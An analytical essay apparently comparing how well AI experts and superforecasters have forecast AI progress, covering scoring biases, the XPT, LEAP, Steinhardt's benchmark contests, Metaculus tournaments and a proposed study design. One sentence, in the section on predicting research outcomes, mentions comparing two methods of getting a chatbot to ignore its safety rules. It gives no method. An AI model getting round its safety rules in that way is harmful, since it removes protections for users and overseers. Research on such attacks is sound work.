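Suppose two groups forecast ten AI milestones. The optimists give every one a 40% chance and the pessimists give every one 15%, so neither group claims to know which are more likely. If progress is fast and eight of them happen, the optimists get a Brier score of 0.32 and the pessimists 0.58. If progress is slow and only one happens, the optimists get 0.18 and the pessimists 0.09. Either way, one group scores much better and will seem to have shown skill on ten separate questions, even though the groups differed only in how many milestones they expected to happen.

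If the winners had excellent reasons for their view of the pace of AI progress, they deserve credit for one important correct forecast rather than ten separate ones.

Paleka and colleagues describe how someone could exploit this deliberately. In 2023, a forecaster who thinks each side has an even chance of winning the 2024 US election could assume that one side will win and base all their forecasts about 2025 politics on that assumption. The forecasts would fail completely half the time but get very good scores the other half, so this strategy is much more likely to rank first than honest forecasting is. People who are sincerely convinced that AI progress will be fast, or that it will be slow, make much the same bet without trying to game the scoring.

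It helps to ask about subjects where surprises have different causes. In the XPT, experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Repeating the test over several years also helps, as long as progress isn't surprisingly fast, or surprisingly slow, the whole time. Some questions can ask for comparisons, such as which of two benchmarks will rise more, because a general belief in fast progress gives no advantage on them. Rewording half the questions as "Will AI *fail* to..." doesn't help, because a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of failure get the same score.

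Researchers can also separate a group's general tilt from its other knowledge when they analyse the results. Dixon (2026), in *Assessing Forecast Accuracy*, examined economic forecasts by Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research. The results suggest that its weakness at long range may come from systematic optimism rather than from a lack of information, in which case a correction for each time range could improve the forecasts. An invented example with three AI benchmarks shows the idea:

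| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 80% | 60% | 40% | |
| Group A's forecast | 60% | 60% | 60% | 267 |
| Group B's forecast | 50% | 30% | 10% | 900 |

Before any correction, Group A is much more accurate. But Group B's forecasts are all exactly 30 points too low, and correcting for that reduces its error to zero, while Group A's stays at 267. Group B misjudged the overall pace but knew exactly which benchmarks would be hard. Because this correction uses the actual results, researchers can use it only to diagnose what went wrong. To improve new forecasts, they would have to estimate the bias from earlier questions and check that it persists.

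### Choosing the questions

The choice of benchmarks can bias the comparison. Benchmarks tend to attract attention when AI systems are starting to make progress on them, so a set of famous ones probably favours people who expect fast progress. A set of tasks that AI has failed at for years would favour people who expect slow progress.

Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted under human direction. Scores get so close to the maximum that there is little left to forecast. A study that runs for several years therefore needs a rule for adding new benchmarks, which the researchers should write down before they know which benchmarks will show progress. They could list every benchmark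 that meets fixed criteria on a certain date and choose from the list at random. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compares AI systems' forecasts on an automatically generated and regularly updated set of 1,000 questions, and something similar could work for groups of people.

Writing questions from news stories after the fact is riskier, because journalists report far more on things that happened than on things that didn't. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly predict more than 80% of the answers in one set of yes-or-no questions made this way.

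They also found that at least 10% of the questions in another set were trivial for anyone who knew they had already been settled. For example, if the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" can already be scored in 2025, the answer must be no, since she would have turned 100 in 2026. They advise using only questions for which every possible answer could have been checked by the scoring date. This would also remove the bias towards fast progress that comes from counting AI milestones as soon as they happen.

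Adding questions on which both groups are nearly certain of the same answer increases the number of questions but provides little evidence about which group forecasts better, because both groups would get almost the same score. The same is true of the XPT's extinction forecasts.

Researchers can use a pilot survey to find questions on which the groups disagree and neither group's forecast is close to 0% or 100%. This doesn't favour either group, provided that the researchers choose the questions before any outcomes are known. They should still report how often the groups agreed, because agreement is common. In LEAP's first three surveys, experts and superforecasters gave statistically indistinguishable answers for 69% of the forecasts relevant to the pace of AI progress.

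### When there is no outcome to check

For questions that may stay open for decades, researchers can fall back on intersubjective resolution, which scores forecasts against other people's judgments. They can have a panel give its verdict later, as in LEAP, or get a score immediately by asking participants to predict other people's current forecasts.

Caviola and Saad (2025) used this kind of peer prediction in *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. They questioned 67 people, including specialists in the topic, AI researchers, philosophers and seven professional forecasters. The median participant gave a 20% chance that digital minds would exist by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Those forecasts may never be scored, because people may still disagree in 2050 about whether a computer feels anything. Caviola and Saad therefore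 also asked participants to forecast their peers' answers, and examined whether people who did this well held different views about digital minds.

Here too, a forecaster could seem to understand the subject when they only know the judges. Caviola and Saad say their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. Someone who goes to the same conferences as the respondents would have a good idea of the median answer, but an outsider with a better theory of consciousness might guess it badly.

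Reciprocal scoring is meant to fix this by choosing the peers carefully. Organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, split them into separate teams, and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median. They hope everyone will expect the other team to work hard and get near the truth, which would make looking for the truth the best way to win.

Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers can fail if they all expect each other to make little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win only if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if they know that one of them always does the serious modelling,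 the others' best choice is to do it too.

Private information is a bigger problem for AI. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster cares about both the truth and the prize, and her best answer is a weighted average:

report = w × her own estimate + (1 − w) × what she expects the others to say

If she has no reason to think the others will differ from her, the two parts are the same and she reports what she believes. But suppose she works at an AI company and has seen an unreleased model. She puts the chance of some breakthrough at 60% but expects the other team to say 20%. If w is 0.25, she should report 30%.

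Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people had an independent 10% chance of discovering the same fact, the chance that all 50 would miss it would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This may work for an article in an obscure language, but it would hardly work for a company secret. Reciprocal scoring may therefore lower the scores of people who use the knowledge that could make industry researchers better forecasters.

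The experiment with the $100 prizes also tested reciprocal scoring. Participants rewarded for matching a panel of superforecasters had a median score of −0.52, practically the same as the −0.53 for those rewarded for matching reality. On a second measure, which used the full range of outcomes each person thought likely, the group matching superforecasters did slightly worse (−0.51 compared with −0.61). This is decent evidence that reciprocal scoring gets people to make an effort. But the 1,284 online participants answered ten questions that would be settled within a month, with plenty of data to look up, so the result doesn't show that two teams who agree about AI in 2100 are right.

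Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call such measures a silver standard, with real outcomes as the gold standard. They recommend attaching a reciprocal question to every long-range one so that forecasters get some feedback within days instead of decades. They also want researchers to trust these scores only where the scores prove useful, for example by predicting things that can later be checked.

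### How LEAP's scenario question became a probability

LEAP asked its panelists to read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and forecast what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. The first version of the report presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. A footnote gave a third interpretation, the probability that panelists would choose that scenario.

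The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows that these questions have different correct answers. Suppose Maria thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Then the chance that "rapid" gets the most votes is 23%, but the share of votes she should forecast is

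0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

That is the best answer if forecasts are scored by squared error, as they were in LEAP. If LEAP had used absolute error, Maria's best answer would have been 20%. Few people would work this out halfway through a long survey, and this question alone was three and a half pages long.

Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, first spotted the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the text, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. Correcting the text doesn't fix the answers, though. One superforecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and titotal thinks many others probably did too. Comparing the groups' forecasts may therefore mean comparing answers to different questions.

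The institute used the complicated wording so that it could score the question in 2030. Ezra Karger also argued that forecasting the panel's verdict usefully separates a stubborn person's own opinion from what the group will say. titotal replied that one number can't separate the two. A person who answers 50% may think rapid progress is as likely as not, or may think the panel will answer at random whatever happens. It would be better to ask people directly what they believe and then add a second question that can be scored.

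titotal and the institute agree that this was only one of 18 questions and doesn't undermine the rest of the report. Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious, since it included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Someone who expected less than that had no suitable option.

### A study that could decide the matter

The number of questions depends on how small a difference the study has to detect. Suppose one group's forecasts match the true chance q, and the other group's are off by d. The better group's expected lead on the Brier score reaches twice its standard error after

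n = 16q(1 − q)/d²

unrelated questions. If q is 70% and the gap is 20 percentage points, that means 84 questions. A study this size would still miss the difference about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes roughly twice as many, or about 165, and a 10-point gap takes four times that.

A realistic study could aim to detect the 20-point gap with 400 questions, asking 50 every six months for four years, five on each of ten subjects. If questions on the same subject in the same round correlate at 0.2 and the rest are unrelated, each batch of five is equivalent to 2.8 independent questions, and the whole set to about 222. Asking ten questions on each of five subjects would reduce that to 143. The true figure would be below 222, because a burst of AI progress affects several subjects and rounds at once, but 222 leaves some margin above the 165 needed.

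| Subjects | Questions | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores; length of real tasks that AI completes | 80 | Judgement of the overall pace |
| Which of two benchmarks gains more; which of two methods does better | 80 | Technical knowledge apart from the pace |
| Use of AI by firms; jobs and wages | 80 | Knowledge of how technology spreads |
| Chips and energy; laws and accidents | 80 | Knowledge of what surrounds the technology |
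| Climate technology; medicine without AI | 80 | Forecasting skill outside AI |

The study would mainly compare AI researchers with superforecasters, starting with 100 people in each group so that 60 are likely to remain at the end. Safety specialists, economists and members of the public could answer the same questions as secondary groups. Everyone would get the same pay, accuracy prizes and week to answer, and the study team would record how long each person took. A random half of each group would receive a short briefing on recent results. Three of the five questions in each batch would close after six months and two after two years, so the last questions would close five and a half years after the start.

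This comes to about eight questions a month, compared with LEAP's five or six, so the workload is heavy but feasible. If AI researchers did better only on the first row of the table, a correct view of the pace could explain their whole lead. A lead on both rows would be much better evidence that technical knowledge helps. If superforecasters who got the briefing did as well as the researchers, the researchers' advantage would mostly come from information that anyone could read.

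## AI experts and superforecasters on questions that have been settled

Nobody has run a study that large. The closest is the XPT, whose 38 resolved questions cover renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons as well as AI. Some smaller sets of settled questions deal only with AI, but most of them don't compare experts with superforecasters.

### Accuracy across all 38 questions

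The Forecasting Research Institute published its scores in September 2025. Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations of individual accuracy, which wasn't statistically significant. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random member of the most accurate group would beat a random member of the least accurate group about 55% of the time.

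A gap can be real without being statistically significant. With 80 people in one group and 89 in the other, chance differences between people would give the gap a standard error of about 0.15 standard deviations, so the true gap could be anything from zero to nearly half a standard deviation. Each field had fewer experts than either of these group sizes, so the actual uncertainty is larger.

Both groups were far more accurate than the public. The college graduates who answered the same questions scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Effort may explain some of the gap, because the participants spent months on the tournament and the graduates only took a survey.

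Taking a median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift someone from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile. Even so, there was only weak evidence that the two groups' medians beat a forecast of no change, and no evidence that they beat a simple extension of the trend, which did about as well.

The near-zero correlations between participants' accuracy and their views about long-term risks weren't significant either. But they don't rule out a connection, because 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill, and noise hides correlations. Roughly,

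observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of score differences due to lasting skill)

If lasting skill explains a quarter of the variance in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 will appear as 0.15. With 169 participants, the standard error is about 0.08, so the institute could only just have detected a correlation that small. Combining questions on different topics could also hide a correlation. Someone who expected every kind of technology to advance quickly would have scored well on the AI questions, badly on the climate ones and about average overall.

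### The four AI outcomes

The groups did differ on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group gave to the results that AI systems later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The benchmarks are MATH (mathematics contest problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from secondary-school to professional level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text).

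| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** | |

The experts' benchmark forecasts were better than these low percentages suggest. The percentages seem to be the forecast chances of a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, the three results fell between the 57th and 79th percentiles of the experts' forecasts, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see a quarter of results fall above the 75th percentile. The same results fell between the 80th and 93rd percentiles of the superforecasters' forecasts. That is harder to explain as bad luck, although a single surprise about language models could have caused all three misses.

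On the Olympiad, the Brier scores of about 0.84 and 0.95 make the two groups look about *equally* bad, because the Brier score barely separates two forecasts that are both close to the wrong end of the scale. A likelihood ratio separates them better. It is the probability one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave:

8.6% / 2.3% ≈ 3.7

Someone who had trusted the two forecasts equally before the result should afterwards favour the experts' by 3.7 to 1, a probability of about 79%. A £1 bet on a gold medal would have returned about £43 at the odds implied by the superforecasters' forecast and about £12 at the odds implied by the experts'.

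If no AI system had reached gold by then, the result would have favoured the superforecasters much less than the actual result favoured the AI experts. The ratio would have been 97.7% to 91.4%, or about 1.07, which is almost no evidence.

Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1, which would be strong evidence for the experts if the questions were unrelated. But with the correlation of 0.6 assumed earlier, the four questions count for about 1.4, and the combined ratio drops to something like 4 to 1. (Even that is rough, since the chance of "at least this score" isn't quite what a likelihood ratio needs.)

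Superforecasters in the tournament may have expected less progress partly because they expected less spending. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, compares forecasts of how much the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024. The median superforecaster said $35 million and the median expert $60 million. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run already cost about $60 million in 2023, though it may have counted costs slightly differently.

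The participants who gave low forecasts wrote that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting back, and that developers were running short of text to train on. One team expected GPT-4 not to be much larger than the existing model Chinchilla. This base-rate reasoning looked sensible and works well on most subjects, but it fails when a field is about to move outside its recent range. The experts' higher forecast also didn't come from AI knowledge alone, because about a third of the experts in this comparison specialised in neither AI nor existential risk in general.

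Experts were again more optimistic than superforecasters, this time about climate technology, but here their optimism made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

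### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

A forecasting contest that began a year before the XPT gives a different picture of what AI researchers knew. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley whose group had released the MATH benchmark, describes it in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). In August 2021, his group commissioned forecasts through the prediction platform Hypermind of the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, and forecasters gave full probability distributions.

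They badly underestimated language models. For June 2022, they forecast 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the results were 50.3% and about 68%, both in the far tails of their forecast distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video-recognition benchmark and somewhat slower on one that tests whether image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering.

The MATH result came out on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecasters would have overestimated progress if the result had come out a day later. A score based on one date can therefore depend heavily on luck, although the forecasters would have failed to foresee the jump either way.

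Steinhardt thought that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. In 2021 he had been surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and he considered himself more bullish about progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far out of reach. This evidence is anecdotal, since no researchers had registered forecasts that he could check, but it counts against the idea that people in the field saw rapid progress coming while outsiders didn't.

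The contest doesn't show how superforecasters would have done. Steinhardt sometimes used that word for the Hypermind forecasters, but he meant generalists with a strong record, and a different firm keeps the official list. He also called Eli Lifland a superforecaster, but Lifland replied that he wasn't officially one. Lifland's own MATH forecast was even further off than the crowd's. Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which made some of the distributions too narrow. Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that this explained why his range for MMLU missed the result, but only a 10% chance that his MATH forecast would have avoided a miss without the limit.

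Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast performance on MATH in 2026. They also underestimated the pace of progress, since the score reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

The experts did better the next year. Steinhardt published his own forecasts before it began, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with the results. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, which fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecast distributions. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU, even though they had an extra month and could have read his predictions. At one point their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although he calculated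 that combining two published methods would give 74.2%.

Neither rule of thumb from the XPT would have worked on the MATH benchmark. A forecast of "no change" made in August 2021 would have been more than 40 percentage points too low the following June. Extending that rise in a straight line would then have given a forecast of over 90% for June 2023, which was more than 20 points too high.

Steinhardt had written down where he expected improvements to come from, so he could check his reasoning as well as his numbers. He had found a gain of 14 points on MATH easy to imagine, and by his count the actual gain was 18. He later attributed about 5 points to a larger model, 4 to a better balance between model size and training data, 2 to more data, and 8 to training on step-by-step worked solutions, with 1 point lost because the model had seen less mathematics. He had listed most of these factors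 but had forgotten that new models would train on more data.

This is some of the best evidence that technical knowledge helps, because a vague belief in fast progress wouldn't be enough to identify the causes and get their sizes roughly right. But it covers only two benchmarks, and he judged his own forecasts. The Metaculus crowd also did as well as he did, though some of them may have relied on what researchers like him had published.

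He also ranked the XPT's forecasts for 2024 before the results were known, using Metaculus's forecasts from August 2023, which drew on an extra year of information, as a stand-in for the truth. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MMLU, the chances were 50% and 30%. A well-placed 95th percentile should be exceeded only 5% of the time, so both groups had been too sure that scores wouldn't go very high. He ranked the experts above the superforecasters, as did the institute's later scores.

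Changes in the superforecasters' MATH forecasts during the tournament suggest that some of the experts' lead came from hearing news earlier, and that superforecasters could partly catch up by reading it. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the record that a Google model called Minerva had just set. Steinhardt thinks they had failed to anticipate Minerva and that many experts may have heard about it in time. In the later round, superforecasters raised their forecasts a lot. One participant pointed to Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

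The tournament may also have missed some of the best-informed forecasts. A reader of Steinhardt's post who took part in both Hypermind's contest and the XPT said he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public. When another reader argued that prediction markets should welcome inside information, the participant replied that he was obliged to keep the score secret. If others with such knowledge also stayed out, the XPT results understate how well people inside AI companies could forecast if they were free to use everything they knew.

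Even the result of a benchmark question can be disputed. In August 2023, soon after Steinhardt's question closed, a reader pointed out that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% on MATH with a tool that let it run code. Another reader replied that the benchmark's rules didn't allow calculators or scripts. Counting the GPT-4 result raises the record by almost 15 points, from below the experts' median forecast of 80% for 2024 to above it.

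### The Metaculus tournament on AI progress

Metaculus has a larger set of settled AI questions, though its users include both specialists and generalists. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned forecasts from the site on questions with time horizons from six months to more than six years, with prize money for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers.

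On average, the site's combined forecasts were neither too fast nor too slow, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also overestimated economic indicators, but by a margin small enough to be chance. Someone who expected everything about AI to move faster than the crowd did would have made better forecasts about benchmarks and worse ones about the rest.

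Some of the overestimates may have little to do with AI. The computing questions relied partly on a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations, and some of the leading machines don't contain the kind of chip AI developers use. The number of new papers in a six-month period depends partly on when conferences set their deadlines.

The forecasts weren't very accurate. Metaculus scored them with a logarithmic rule under which higher is better and zero is the score for spreading probability evenly over the whole range. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions with numerical answers, and about 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. That percentage is better than it looks, because even a perfect forecast can score below zero. A perfect forecast of the total of two dice, for example, would beat an even spread only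 two-thirds of the time, because it gives low probabilities to totals such as 2 and 12, which sometimes come up. The comparison with other questions is also harsh, because the AI questions closed unusually long before their answers were known.

In an earlier series on the site, from late 2019 and early 2020, the forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety specialists. They averaged 1.77 on 11 settled questions with numerical answers. The questions were different and may have been easier, so the higher score may not be due to the specialists.

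### LEAP's first outcomes

LEAP's forecasts are more recent, so its forecasters had already seen several years of surprises. The median expert still forecast that the best score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 would be only 14%, shortly before GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The best score can't now be lower than 33%, and the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

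With only 15 problems, however, luck could produce much of this result. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five about 5% of the time. If four equally good models tried independently, at least one would solve five or more about 18% of the time. A reader of the institute's post also pointed out that the four leading models at the time of the survey had solved one problem each and three different problems between them, so their combined score was already 20%. The experts' forecast was probably too low, but the miss is less dramatic than it looks from comparing 14% with 33%.

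A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. The result therefore does not show that superforecasters understood the benchmark less well than the experts did.

Forecasts in a separate survey about 2025 were much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median forecasts with the results. Two of the starting scores rose sharply when OpenAI presented its o3 model, so the table below gives those scores before and after the presentation.

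| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The median forecast for a fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. Across the five benchmarks, the median was almost exactly right twice, too high once and too low twice, and only the Cybench forecast was far off. People who forecast AI can evidently learn to expect rapid progress on benchmarks. But Epoch AI reports one median for all forecasters, so its figures don't show whether specialists learned faster than generalists.

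METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest time horizon that any system would reach at 80% success by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reported median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

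On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median forecast for the whole year and came close to the other two medians. With almost eight months left, all three looked likely to be too low.

The survey stayed open for another three days, so anyone who answered late could have known the new record. The published medians combine early and late answers, so a group that tended to answer near the deadline could appear more skilled because its members had read the news. To score this question fairly, the institute would have to separate the forecasts made before 8 May from those made afterwards.

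The groups differed more on when a system would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert gave this an even chance by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The experts' answers imply a slowdown, because going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace the record would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The superforecasters, who are generalists, expected faster progress than the experts on this question, and their short-term and long-term answers are more consistent.

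As of early October 2026, the institute does not appear to have published accuracy scores that compare LEAP's groups. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting, and LEAP should slowly reduce it. The first scores could make optimists look more accurate than they are, because some questions can be settled before their deadline only if AI succeeds. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), for example, panelists estimated the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics.

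### Skill or a general expectation of faster progress

In the XPT, the experts' lead on AI could have come from knowing which tasks AI systems were about to master, or from expecting more progress everywhere. A test on the four forecasts can show how much of the lead the second explanation accounts for. It multiplies the superforecasters' odds on every outcome by 3.44, the typical ratio between the two groups' odds. The result represents imaginary forecasters who share the superforecasters' views on which outcomes were more likely but expect faster progress overall.

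| Outcome | Superforecasters | Superforecasters with odds × 3.44 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 26% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 21% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 46% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold | 2.3% | 7% | 8.6% |

The imaginary forecasters are within five percentage points of the experts on all four questions, so a single difference of opinion about the pace of progress is enough to explain nearly the whole gap. The experts may still have had more detailed knowledge, but they had no way to show it here. All four outcomes happened, so no one could get credit for correctly saying that something wouldn't happen.

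The experts expected too much from climate technology, which makes the optimism explanation more plausible. If the climate forecasts came mainly from climate specialists rather than from the AI experts, the pattern isn't due to a few individuals being optimistic about everything. Specialists may tend to expect more from their own field than outsiders do. In 2022, that tendency would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

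But an expectation of fast progress can also come from knowledge. The experts seem to have heard about Minerva sooner, and anyone who knew how it worked had good reason to expect further gains. Steinhardt supported his expectation with a list of causes. Yet in 2021 he, and probably most of his colleagues, expected slower progress on MATH than the generalists did, which is evidence against a long-standing expert insight. He changed his mind after a large, public miss. The XPT's experts made their forecasts after the same miss, so they may have failed to foresee it but learned from it faster than the superforecasters did.

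By 2026, the superforecasters had mostly caught up with the experts. Among panelists who answered both LEAP's first survey and its eighth, the gap between experts' and superforecasters' average ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 points on a ten-point scale, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Both groups raised their ratings, but the superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much. Any advantage the experts had from expecting faster progress would disappear once the superforecasters expected it too.

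The XPT questions that resolve in 2030 should better distinguish between the explanations. They cover the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, US spending on computer research, software's share of the American economy, and more on hydrogen and carbon capture. AI could do very well on benchmarks yet hardly affect some of these by 2030. If the experts simply lean towards predicting faster change, that will make their forecasts more accurate on questions where change is fast and less accurate on the rest.

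## What AI researchers can foresee about AI capabilities

The 2030 questions won't be answered for years, but Kahneman and Klein's conditions are another way to judge how much to trust AI researchers' forecasts. The subject must be regular enough to learn, and the forecaster must have practised on it with prompt feedback. AI research meets these conditions for some forecasts but not others.

A researcher who trains a small model usually learns within days or weeks whether an idea worked, but someone who predicts that AI will do a certain job by 2040 may have to wait until 2040 to find out. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so most of them hadn't been in it long enough to make a ten-year forecast and see whether it was right.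 According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), most of the people Michie polled at a London lecture series in 1972 thought something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. They were right about the years up to 2022, but by then it was probably too late for most of them to learn from the result.

Quick results improve a researcher's forecasting only if the researcher commits to a prediction first. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), for example, lists 213 forecasts, nearly all recorded with a probability before the relevant experiment. Of the 185 that could be scored, 110 (59%) came true. That percentage doesn't measure skill, because a forecast given a 40% chance should fail more often than not. But anyone who keeps such a list soon finds out where they are overconfident. One entry gave an 80% chance that a model would score between 70 and 80 on a search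 task, and the model scored 69.29.

### Smooth trends and sudden skills

Some quantities in AI are regular enough to forecast. Sarma and colleagues count among them the growth of computing power, which follows from the economics of hardware, and scaling laws. A scaling law relates the computing power used to train a model to the model's loss, meaning its error on the training task, which for a language model is usually predicting the next word. A common form is

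loss = L₀ + a / Cᵇ

where C is the computing power, L₀ is a floor that no amount of training gets below, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from small models. If b is 0.05, every tenfold increase in C removes about 11% of the loss above the floor. A researcher can therefore train several cheap models, fit the curve and predict the loss of an expensive one.

Time horizons have also grown fairly steadily. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. But a steady trend can leave the date very uncertain. Going from eight-hour tasks to three months of full-time work, or about 500 hours, takes six doublings. That would take two years if the time horizon doubles every four months, and three and a half years if it doubles every seven.

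Particular skills are harder to predict, even when the underlying improvement is smooth. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model fails if it gets any of them wrong. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. The skill seems to appear suddenly to anyone who tracks only whether the model completes the task. A researcher who knew how reliable next year's model would be on each step would still need to know how many steps the task has and whether the model can notice and fix its own mistakes.

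### Which of two ideas will work better

Choosing between research ideas is much closer to researchers' daily work, so their intuition should serve them well here. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, and summarized each one without its results. The task was to predict which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

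Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, took part in the study, five on each of five topics. Of the researchers, 68% had published on their topic, and the rest had read widely about it. Together they judged 45 pairs, spending an average of nine minutes on each.

The majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, while guessing would get 50% on average. With so few pairs, the majority's true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. But a majority vote should make even modest skill easy to detect. If each expert were right 60% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right about 68% of the time.

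Wen and colleagues also selected the most accurate expert on each topic, and those five people together scored 60.0%. This score, which they call a ceiling for human performance, isn't evidence of skill, because they chose the experts using the same pairs used to score them. If five people guessed the answers to nine pairs by tossing coins, the most accurate would get 69% right on average. The experts also didn't agree with each other much. On average, an expert's answer matched the majority's 75% of the time, compared with 69% for five people tossing coins.

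Wen and colleagues trained a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on 6,000 older pairs and their results, and let it search earlier papers. It got 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs right, seven more than the experts did. That lead could partly be luck, but the model also scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, which is far too many for luck to explain the score. Each of those pairs included at least one idea published after the model's original training data ended.

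The experiments with different models help to explain the experts' poor result:

| Model | Before training on past results | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with knowledge up to September 2021 | 45.0% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4.1, with knowledge up to June 2024 | 51.9% | 77.0% |

(Wen and colleagues showed the models each pair twice, in both orders, and marked a model wrong if it changed its mind. A model that guessed afresh each time would therefore score 25%.)

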